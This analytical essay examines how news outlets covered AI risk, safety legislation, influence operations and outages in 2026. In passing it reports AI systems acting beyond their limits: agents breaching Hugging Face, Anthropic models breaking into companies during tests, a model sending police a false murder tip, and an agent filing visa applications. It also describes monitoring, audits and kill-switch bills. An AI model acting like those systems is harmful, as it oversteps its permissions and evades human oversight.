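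Karl Bode, who writes about technology and the press, was angrier in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026). He objected that the New York Times presented Coxon as part of a "rebellion" even though Coxon had been at Anthropic for "all of four months" and had offered no evidence. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in the Irish Times, Linehan (2026) complained that the coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

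The Journal's story about the week supports Bender's description. It quotes a congressman, a filmmaker, a pastor, a counsellor, several software executives, two safety campaigners and Coxon. The laypeople describe their worries, and everyone who discusses the technology works in the industry or campaigns on the subject. No university researcher appears. The coverage was not one-sided, since it included doubts about the danger from Huang and from executives in the Journal's story, but these doubters also came from the industry.

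As a pretraining researcher, Coxon was a good source on how fast models are improving and what colleagues say to one another. He had no special knowledge of whether a superhuman system could kill everyone, which depends on biology, infrastructure and military defence as well as computing. Hubinger's 10 percent estimate has no published calculation behind it. Derbyshire could have asked Hinton what evidence would lower the number, and his answer would have helped viewers judge it.

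Ball's own argument has a gap. He spends a good deal of it on whether machines are conscious, where cognitive scientists such as Anil Seth are certainly better guides than Hinton. Coxon's warning does not depend on consciousness, since a system that people could not control would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything. (Ball also repeats the view that extinction talk distracts from present harms, a claim about readers that experiments can test.)

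Bode misreported Coxon as badly as Durante did. He wrote that Coxon's main concern was that software "has gone sentient, slipped its leash" and was contemplating killing everyone, but Coxon had told CNN that current models were not intelligent enough for that. Bode was right that Coxon produced no documents. However, Coxon was drawing an inference from evidence about the breach that was already public, in OpenAI's report and the outside investigators' findings. The inference is a long one, and Bode could have criticized it without inventing a claim about sentience.

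The Journal made a related slip in the sceptical direction. Its reporters called it "a fringe opinion among industry experts" that AI "will lead to extinction of the human race", and cited no survey. The word "will" again matters, because even Hubinger, who thinks extinction is more than 10 percent likely, would probably not hold the view that the Journal called fringe. The reporters then mention people who think AI could destroy humanity but consider it unlikely. But a reader who remembers only "fringe" will conclude that experts who worry at all are rare, a different claim that would need numbers to support it.

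### An overdue hearing

People who had been warning of extinction for years saw the coverage as overdue. "The message never broke containment until now," Soares told the Journal. Coxon similarly described himself as saying in public what researchers discuss in private. The warning is indeed not new, since the argument of September 2026 is recognisably that of 2014. Zvi Mowshowitz, in TheZvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that current laboratory staff are discouraged from talking about extinction and often have to resign to do so, which would be odd behaviour for companies using the subject as marketing.

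Whether the warnings were overdue for a hearing depends on whether the danger is real, and the amount of coverage isn't evidence that it is. Soares also gains book sales and influence from the attention. His strongest evidence is his improved access to lawmakers. They had been hard to reach, but when he went to Washington to meet one representative, about six came through the room, asking basic questions such as how much time was left and what they should do. Voters were also paying more attention, according to the pollster David Shor, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

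Coxon's thread contained an answer to the lawmakers' second question. He wrote that the Hugging Face breach had made agreements between American laboratories on the pace of development more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. Yeniçağ and Dalmacija Danas printed almost the whole thread, including these points. Mills, Durante and Gizmodo's writer left them out, so their readers learned about the danger but not the possible remedies.

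## How bills, hearings and agreements are covered

The public mostly hears about remedies like the ones Coxon proposed through stories about bills, hearings and agreements. These stories are easier to check than one about a secret exercise, because the text is usually public and sets out who must do what. But legal text is dull, so reporters tend to lead with the politicians' arguments over it, which are often more interesting.

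In autumn 2026, very different outlets covered the same three developments: a forum in Washington on 15 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence two weeks later, and, by early December, three serious bills on the most advanced models.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The forum, called the Pro-Human Assembly, was an event organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rather than a congressional hearing. The closest thing it had to an official text was a list of 33 principles the institute had issued in March, including that humans must remain in charge of AI and that companies must answer for its effects. Reporters came for the speakers, including Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, who spoke just before Steve Bannon, the nationalist former adviser to President Trump.

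Three newsrooms built their headlines on the pairing of Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026), in Axios, described AI as "scrambling traditional political alliances". CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) presented the issue as gaining bipartisan momentum. Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026) went furthest, with a headline in which the two men "unite on AI".

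Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon agreed that the AI industry needed curbs, but agreed on little else. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), a report by NPR, quoted both at length. Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a pause. Bannon wanted to restrict the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to send Chinese nationals in American laboratories home. It would be hard to negotiate a treaty with China while taking those steps. NPR stated in its first paragraph that the pair "showed little sign of agreement over how the technology should be regulated", which is more useful to a voter than calling them "bedfellows".

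Common Dreams, a progressive site, led with a poll and presented weak AI oversight as a product of political corruption. The article quotes Sanders and Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had posted a video about AI the same day. It names Bannon without quoting him and leaves out Sanders's planned ban, the most concrete measure either man announced.

*With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), from the Miami public radio station WLRN, went through the bills one at a time and explained what that ban would cover. The sponsors' summary defined superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans. This is much broader than the usual meaning because it includes systems that only match people. OpenAI had told reporters that month that its newest model already matched people at most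 intellectual work, so the ban might cover a product already on sale. None of the headlines about unlikely allies would have prompted a reader to ask whether it did.

### Four promises at the White House

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models (the most advanced ones) promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it independently. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology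 changes.

*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), published by the conservative site The Western Journal, quoted nearly all of this. It opened with the words "Trying to avoid the heavy hand of regulation", presenting the accord as a way to escape burdensome rules. It also reproduced a post by Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a signatory, calling the commitments "a significant positive step". The slant is plain, but a reader could still learn what the companies had promised.

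Other outlets emphasized different parts of the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". This is fair about enforcement, since the accord is voluntary, but it omits the outside auditor. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, wrote for government staff and stressed the vice president's preference for working with companies over regulating them. The one-sentence introduction to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight, and calls the accord voluntary. Mascellino writes for security staff, many of whom run similar controls at work.

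Tam gives the accord less space in *United States*, a briefing from the law firm Baker McKenzie, treating it as one of the government's voluntary safeguards before turning to laws that bind companies or soon will. California has required safety frameworks and incident reports since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Tam then advises businesses to restrict what their AI systems may do and to prepare ways of switching them off. This is probably the most practical of the reports and the least political.

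Most of these articles appeared within a day or so of the signing. Two months later, Transformer reported in one sentence that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which set a deadline for the accord's third promise. Someone who had read only "police yourselves" in September would have had no reason to expect a deadline.

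### Three bills in December

The same issue of Transformer has the clearest comparison of the three bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models and would let stronger state laws stand. The table is based on their account.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
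|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control of releases | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release |
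| Main peculiarity | No binding federal safety standards | A licensing system | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The summary of the original FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts developers into tiers by how much they and their affiliates spent on AI development over 36 months. WLRN reported that the duties depended on a company's revenue and resources. The difference would matter to a laboratory that spends billions and sells little. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, wrote that developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review.

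The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model. It does not mention limits on the growth of capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues considered the most important part of the later draft. That provision would let a federal testing centre require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

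Hashim's item is openly an argument. It ranks the bills by strength, calls them "an immensely positive sign" and quotes no opponent. A lobbyist could accept every fact in it and reverse the ranking. But it also includes what the editor sees as the SAFE AI Act's main defect, that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

On the same day, a wire story reached a far larger audience. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) opens with models that have "gone rogue", then turns to Jensen Huang's hearings about his affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Its first eleven paragraphs name no bill. They quote a campaigner for mandatory audits and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who cited Huang as proof that technology companies cannot police themselves. Readers learn early that Democrats have an opening and that Trump resists regulation, but not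 what any of the three proposals would require of developers. AP writes for thousands of papers whose readers have never heard of the FRONTIER Act, and many of them would read about AI policy only because of Huang's affair.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) appeared on 18 November, one day before Trahan revised her bill and the SAFE AI sponsors released their outline, so it was too early to cover either. It lists data centers ahead of frontier models, which reflects where the firm expected Congress to act.

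Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) covers the same debate from a progressive position. It carefully lists the proposals in the principles for legislation that Dario Amodei published on 30 November, including evaluators with "employee-like access" and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor. It then quotes Greg Casar, Sanders's partner in the House, who wants a ban instead. Arguing that Amodei's plan was too weak required explaining it, just as praising the accord required The Western Journal to explain it. Partisan outlets can be quite informative about a measure when it is the main subject of the story.

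### How a frame picks the provisions

The Great American AI Act, the June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, was a 269-page draft covering research funding, teacher training, cybersecurity and the safety of large models. Roll Call's headline, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), focused on the clause that would let federal law override state law, while Transformer's, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, focused on the bill's quality and its chances of passing.

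The Roll Call headline frames AI policy as a contest between the states and Washington. Stories framed this way explain one clause precisely. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the subsection by number and explains that Trahan's November revision turned it into "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws survive. Its writer also notes that the trade group's claim of $600 billion in savings from a single national rule depends on the group's own assumptions. In July, a supporter quoted in the launch release, which Capitol Releases reproduced, had praised the bill for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork", much of which the revision would leave in place.

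The details of bills go out of date quickly. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported a Utah legislator's attack on a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act". Three days earlier, the same outlet had explained that the three-year provision came from the June draft and that Trahan had changed the bill's clause on state laws.

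Framing AI policy as a race with China tends to make every rule look like a halt. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September, in remarks quoted by NPR, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us". His objection applies to the Sanders ban but has little to do with the FRONTIER Act, which would require plans, reports and audits. A listener who heard only Johnson would think Congress was choosing between a pause and nothing. Reporters can include other views even when covering an event focused on competition with China. When a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI in 2025, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* highlighted a congressman's statement that neither American nor Chinese AI should come out "until we know it's safe".

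Two accounts of the AI Kill Switch Act, a response to the July breach, differ on who would shut down AI systems. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* in the conservative Washington Examiner, introduces the bill as giving the government power to shut down risky models. WLRN describes it as requiring companies to maintain ways of shutting down their own systems. Conservative readers may well accept a requirement on companies but dislike a new government power.

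News stories that cover a bill as a contest between parties may not explain what the bill would do, and which side is winning can change overnight. In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. In Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Hashim admitted that after two senators announced a deal on the ban, he had written that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight". Less than 24 hours later the deal had collapsed, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

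Jobs and children appear in these stories mostly when reporters leave frontier safety aside. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) covers a Utah bill that would have required a child protection plan for popular chatbots, and mentions that the FRONTIER Act leaves state rules protecting minors in place. Reporters writing about rogue agents have no reason to mention that clause, though parents may care about it more than any other in the Act.

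### From Altman's hearing to SB 53

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for licensing of the most powerful AI models, an odd and memorable request from the head of the leading company. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how openly OpenAI argued for licensing at the time and how far political opinion later moved against regulation.

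The Senate soon became harder to cover when Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" without reporters present. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that this helped defeat several bills because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. They opposed the closed sessions at the time and now want open ones, while Schumer blames Republicans for the bills' failure. The effect on coverage is harder to dispute, because reporters could not check claims that executives made in private.

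California's SB 1047 would have required developers to assess risks, use reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits, according to the legislative analysis posted by California Compute (2025). It would also have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models. In 2024, Myrow's *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* on NPR mentioned the bill's $100 million threshold and the attorney general's power to sue, but not the audits or the board. Most of the short report covered a dispute about innovation. The computer scientist Andrew Ng predicted "lawyers' fees" without more safety, Nancy Pelosi called the bill well intentioned but ill informed, and Elon Musk supported it.

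Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 while agreeing that California should not wait for a catastrophe. Later state bills required less. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that they moved away from liability towards transparency, and Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called California's next attempt "watered-down". SB 53 became law and is the basis for California's entry in Tam's list of duties.

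By the end of 2026, Democrats in Congress had sponsored bills containing much of what had divided their party in 2024, including outside testing and a power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would even create the kind of licence Altman had requested. Hashim wrote that the act would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does, which few readers of the accord coverage would have guessed. The argument about innovation continues, but disputes in the trade press are now largely about who does the testing and whether states may go further.

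### Two readings of the midterms

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. They wrote that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy", and cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of respondents said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

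The law firm Crowell & Moring said concerns about AI played a "seminal role" in the elections, citing an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote.

That figure is hard to interpret because the question doesn't separate voters angry about electricity prices from those afraid of extinction. Voters can also call an issue a major factor and still vote for their usual party. The votes on more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers are better evidence, because voters had to decide on the issue itself.

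Crowell & Moring expected Democrats to press for laws on data centers, frontier safety and workers' welfare, but warned that divided government made the scope and timing uncertain. Lau and colleagues instead described a quarrel among Democrats, in which some incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. In December, Transformer's editors published a series on the next presidential race, *2028: The AI Election*, in which Hashim argues that ignoring AI would be risky for candidates. That prediction also serves the interests of Transformer, which covers AI politics.

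### Whether coverage moved legislators

Legislators say they follow the news. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) begins, "There's been a lot of news and warnings this week about AI". Senator Schiff posted it on 13 September, five days after Coxon resigned, and introduced the MONITOR Act within twelve weeks. But he also wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI and had heard about the existential threat for years. The post praises the idea of independent monitors inside companies, which Amodei had proposed the day before, so Schiff could have taken the idea from an executive's essay as easily as from news coverage.

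Dates rule out a simple story for several other measures:

- Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note. Warner's staff must have drafted it earlier.
- The FRONTIER Act followed two days later, but grew out of the June draft.
- Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September, before Coxon resigned.
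- The White House was in "advanced talks" with laboratories about voluntary standards by 1 July, three months before the accord.

The Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's admission, and the Stop Rogue AI Act of 9 September, whose sponsors cited the breach, are better candidates for bills influenced by news coverage. Even so, the sponsors may have been responding to the breach itself and merely learned of it from the coverage. The title of the Stop Rogue AI Act is weak evidence that the coverage had some influence, because reporters had used the word "rogue" and the companies had not when they announced the breach. The evidence is weak because people spoke of rogue AI long before 2026.

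Some documents reached Congress with little help from heavy media coverage. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a bill on monitoring self-improving AI as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of AI companies. Senator Scott Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois safety laws similarly used new reports on the breach in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Wiener's office.

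Policy changes can also have explanations that don't involve news coverage. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking ability, and sees it most clearly among Trump's officials. In Utah, the White House sent a letter calling the state's frontier AI bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

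No published study appears to have measured the effect of AI safety coverage on legislators. Comparing weekly counts of news articles with counts of members' press releases and speeches on AI would not isolate that effect, because a real event would raise both even if coverage had no influence. A better test would compare similar events that got different amounts of coverage. For example, on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during tests. If members kept citing the Hugging Face breach but seldom mentioned Anthropic's case, even after allowing for the greater scale of the first breach, coverage would be a likely reason.

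None of this had yet produced a federal law. Eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Saxena quoted Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the package, calling the process "frustratingly slow", while *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expressed amazement that the FRONTIER Act had gone from draft to bill in seven weeks. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would shield electricity customers from some of the costs of data centers, an issue voters already knew about from their own electricity bills.

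## Disinformation, cyberattacks and databases built from news

The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would make developers report safety incidents. For now, the public learns about misuse mainly when a company or a security agency chooses to disclose it, because hardly anyone else can see it. Only OpenAI can read what a propagandist typed into ChatGPT, and a firm that loses its customer files may never find out whether the thief used an AI agent. Reporters can ask outside experts about a company's account, but the experts can't check it against the logs either.

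Most such accounts are collections of case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), for example, reports that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The company chooses the cases, so they can't show how common misuse is or how much of it the company misses. Like publishing alarming test results, publishing these cases also brings the company publicity, here for looking vigilant.

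### One report in nine news stories

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that used ChatGPT. In the Russian one, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. In the Iranian one, Bogus Bylines, operatives invented seven journalists. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the operation's articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran.

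OpenAI rated both campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which grades the spread of an influence campaign from 1 to 6. Category 1 campaigns stay on one platform, and Category 2 campaigns reach several platforms with little sign that real people pass them on. Dark Clark received a 5, the first that OpenAI had given, because politicians in several countries had apparently reacted to it. The Iranian articles received a 4 and the Iranian social media comments a 2. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, those comments typically drew single- or double-digit likes, views and replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts.

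The incident with the widest reach began in Peru. The operatives claimed to have posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), an NPR report, a Polish outlet covered one event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI also described a fake recording of a water company official saying that Bolivia's government was about to cut off La Paz's water, which the government had to deny.

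A campaign's rating on this scale therefore depends partly on press coverage. Without the Polish news report, news of the school event might not have spread beyond Peru, and the same campaign would probably have received a lower rating.

AI played a modest part. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and the fake centre's staff produced much of its published material themselves. AI mattered more to the Iranians. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped them write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which would have been much harder for them a few years earlier.

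OpenAI also warned that the operatives exaggerated. Some asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, and the Iranians measured their social media impact with a misleading calculation.

To convey all this, a news story had to report the ratings, the weak response to the comments and the operatives' exaggeration. CNA reported all three, as did two short reports, Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*, from Kazakhstan, and Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, from India. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, from Italy, quoted the ratings at length and left out the other two. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, did roughly the reverse for a security news site. None of the three facts appeared in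 The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026, wire copy from AFP), Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* or Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*.

| Report | Ratings | Weak response to comments | Operatives exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNA | 5 and 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Qazinform | 5, 4 and 2 | Yes | Yes |
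| Business Today | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| KJZZ (NPR) | None | Partly | Yes |
| Antoniuk | None | Yes | No |
| Il Tempo | 5 and 4 | No | No |
| The Straits Times (AFP) | None | No | No |
| Digital Trends | None | No | No |
| Hindustan Times | None | No | No |

AFP's version matters most because many papers print its copy. Its second sentence presents the report as the latest sign that states can easily use AI to spread propaganda "on a mass scale". Nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026 is six or seven a month. But the omissions didn't all make the story scarier, because leaving out the ratings also removed the most alarming fact in OpenAI's report, the Category 5 rating. Hindustan Times relayed useful qualifications from CNN that none of the outlets appeared to be a major mainstream news organisation and that OpenAI could not establish that Iran's government was behind the campaign.

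The phrase "US newsrooms" in the Digital Trends headline needs qualification. One article reached a small paper, the Port St. Joe Star, through a contributor service called PeaceVoice. The publisher hadn't checked who wrote it because he had worked with the service for years. White's Mr. Gates relied on his wire agencies in much the same way. Another fake journalist posted in the community section of the progressive site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without prior staff review. Middle East Monitor, which published at least 21 of the articles, is in London.

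Reporters can find space to mention how few people a campaign reached when that is what makes the story funny. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed a Chinese operation that tried to stir up anger about data centers, and PC Gamer reported in its headline that the operation had "achieved basically nothing".

### The forecasts for 2024

Two years earlier, with elections due in many countries, the main worry was that AI would flood voters with lies. Straight Arrow reported that the US Department of Homeland Security expected Russia, Iran and China to try to use AI to influence the presidential election. It also cited a firm's estimate that deepfakes and other AI-generated content had risen 900 percent in a year. The estimate measures how much people made, not how much voters saw or believed. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University described widespread concern that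 people would use AI to "wreak havoc come election time".

The early findings were much less alarming. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five operations, none of which scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Silicon Republic's *OpenAI disrupts threat actors that were using its AI models* quoted the company's description, "evolution, not revolution". The Record noted that Meta had reached a similar conclusion about its own platforms. After the elections, Meta reported that AI content had made up less than 1 percent of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, examined 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

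Havoc on the scale people feared did not occur, but the companies' findings have a weakness. Goldstein warned at the time against relying too heavily on OpenAI's report. OpenAI can rate only the operations it catches, and those that hide well are probably better run.

OpenAI's later ratings also changed. It gave a 2 to a campaign that posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook, most of which got no reaction, and in June 2026 it gave another campaign a 1. A fake Russian institute reached the lower end of Category 3 in August (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*), and Dark Clark received a 5 in October. The campaigns that spread in 2026 did so through school staff, researchers and editors whom the operatives had fooled. The mass commenting that people had feared still mostly failed, although the forecasters of 2024 might see the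 later ratings as a delayed vindication.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November, computer failures hit Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Marriott hotel chain and the NSA. The FAA's failure grounded departing flights across the United States for more than four hours. Many people suspected AI. Some assumed the FAA had broken its network by introducing an AI tool, and a Facebook video with over 57,000 likes suggested that 17 November might bring an "AI takeover" (Wilkins, 2026, *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*).

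KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story, lists the stated causes of the outages. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said "AI / agents" had not caused its outage. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, Apple an internal update, and the NSA scheduled maintenance. The government and most of the companies said there was no evidence of a connection between the outages or of a cyberattack.

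AI did have an indirect role in at least one case. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some NSA systems had failed to restart after this patching.

Editors differed widely in how confidently they linked AI to tech outages. The Associated Press asked in its headline whether outages could be the new normal and added that AI was "raising the stakes". The Los Angeles Times ran nearly the same text as *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), which presented AI as a possible cause of future outages. The headline of Mathis's digest item for The Week, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (2026), assumed that AI had caused the present ones.

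Mathis cited a Washington Sun report that experts attributed most of the failures to repairs of flaws that AI had found. Of the causes the organisations gave, only the NSA's clearly fits this explanation, and Mathis also quoted a columnist who thought the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". Even if the Sun was right, few readers would take "AI-driven outage" to mean an outage caused by an engineer's hurried patch.

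TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) had the most careful headline, which went on to say that AI cyberattacks were not to blame. The article listed the causes, explained the indirect role of patching, and quoted a security specialist who pointed out that timing alone does not establish a common cause. Its claim about 13 years is shakier because it relies on one researcher's calculation. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the tracking service Downdetector recorded the busiest week in 12 months but found longer-term patterns that were "far from unprecedented".

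Rebel News' *Rubio says there is no evidence a week of outages at Microsoft* handled the same suspicion carelessly. After the official denials, the Canadian site's staff introduced "a second theory" about AI. They then listed an Anthropic model that had repeatedly submitted a real government form during tests, another that had sent police a false murder tip, and an agent that had filed visa applications. Nothing in the passage connects any of these with an outage. Each sentence might pass a fact-check, but a reader would come away thinking that the AI theory had evidence behind it.

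Even the reporting on the rumours had a problem with numbers. Sabin's Axios story, headlined "Bots fueled tech outage conspiracy theories", used data that the monitoring firm PeakMetrics had shared exclusively. It reported that suspected bots wrote about 30 percent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories about the outages. But suspected bots were also common in other posts about the one outage for which Sabin gave a comparison, at the software company Workday, where they wrote 34 percent of the conspiratorial posts and 27 percent of the others. PeakMetrics used software to decide which accounts were bots and which posts were conspiratorial, and errors in either step could account for the seven-point gap.

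In *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, Watford (2026) quotes the political scientist Joseph Uscinski, who warned against treating viral posts as evidence of a wider shift in belief. Some emergency managers were more worried, because false alarms can make people distrust real ones.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

A real alarm came on 24 November, a week after the last of the outages, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), criminals had taken tools designed for testing an organisation's defences and run them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC stressed that the criminals exploited old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords.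 AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

The agency's evidence is better than the evidence for the theories about the outages, because the agency deals with victims directly. Still, "marked" could mean a rise of a third or a tripling. The Ukrainian site UA.News summarized a TechCrunch article about the NCSC's post under the headline *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The headline replaced "marked" with "sharp", though the text mentioned only "several" incidents and repeated that the weaknesses were not new.

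Outages that ground planes are easier to report than attacks that guess passwords. Galtung and Ruge would have pointed to the difference in timing, since the outages affected millions of people on particular days, while the attacks accumulated over three months at organisations that mostly preferred not to discuss them. The Associated Press mixed the two in a later version of its outage story. When news broke that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system, its reporters added the breach to the opening paragraph, beside the frozen inboxes and delayed flights. They explained further down that nobody had tied the outages to hackers, but a hurried reader would have seen the breach and the outages listed together.

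The NCSC's own messages could also confuse someone who read only headlines. In November it emphasised familiar weaknesses, and about a week later it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two are compatible because the November post was about the cheap tools that ordinary criminals were already using, while the December one was about the progress of frontier models.

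### Counting incidents from press reports

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, is the best known of several efforts to count AI's harms systematically. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors count an event as an incident if someone alleges that an AI system was involved in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. If the event is already in the database, they attach the new report to it. The incident numbers passed 1,000 in 2025.

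The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. Its software scans a worldwide news feed, picks out articles about AI causing harm, and groups those about the same event. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as injury, violations of rights, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. It classes an event in which such harm was only plausible as a hazard.

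These definitions leave room for interpretation. The NSA's outage might count under the OECD's word "indirectly", since AI found a flaw and the patch for it led to the outage, but the chain of causes is long enough that an editor could reasonably reject it. Merging also complicates the counts. Bogus Bylines could be one incident or nearly 100, and the Hugging Face breach, which involved 700 attacking agents, could count the same as a single chatbot giving one customer bad advice.

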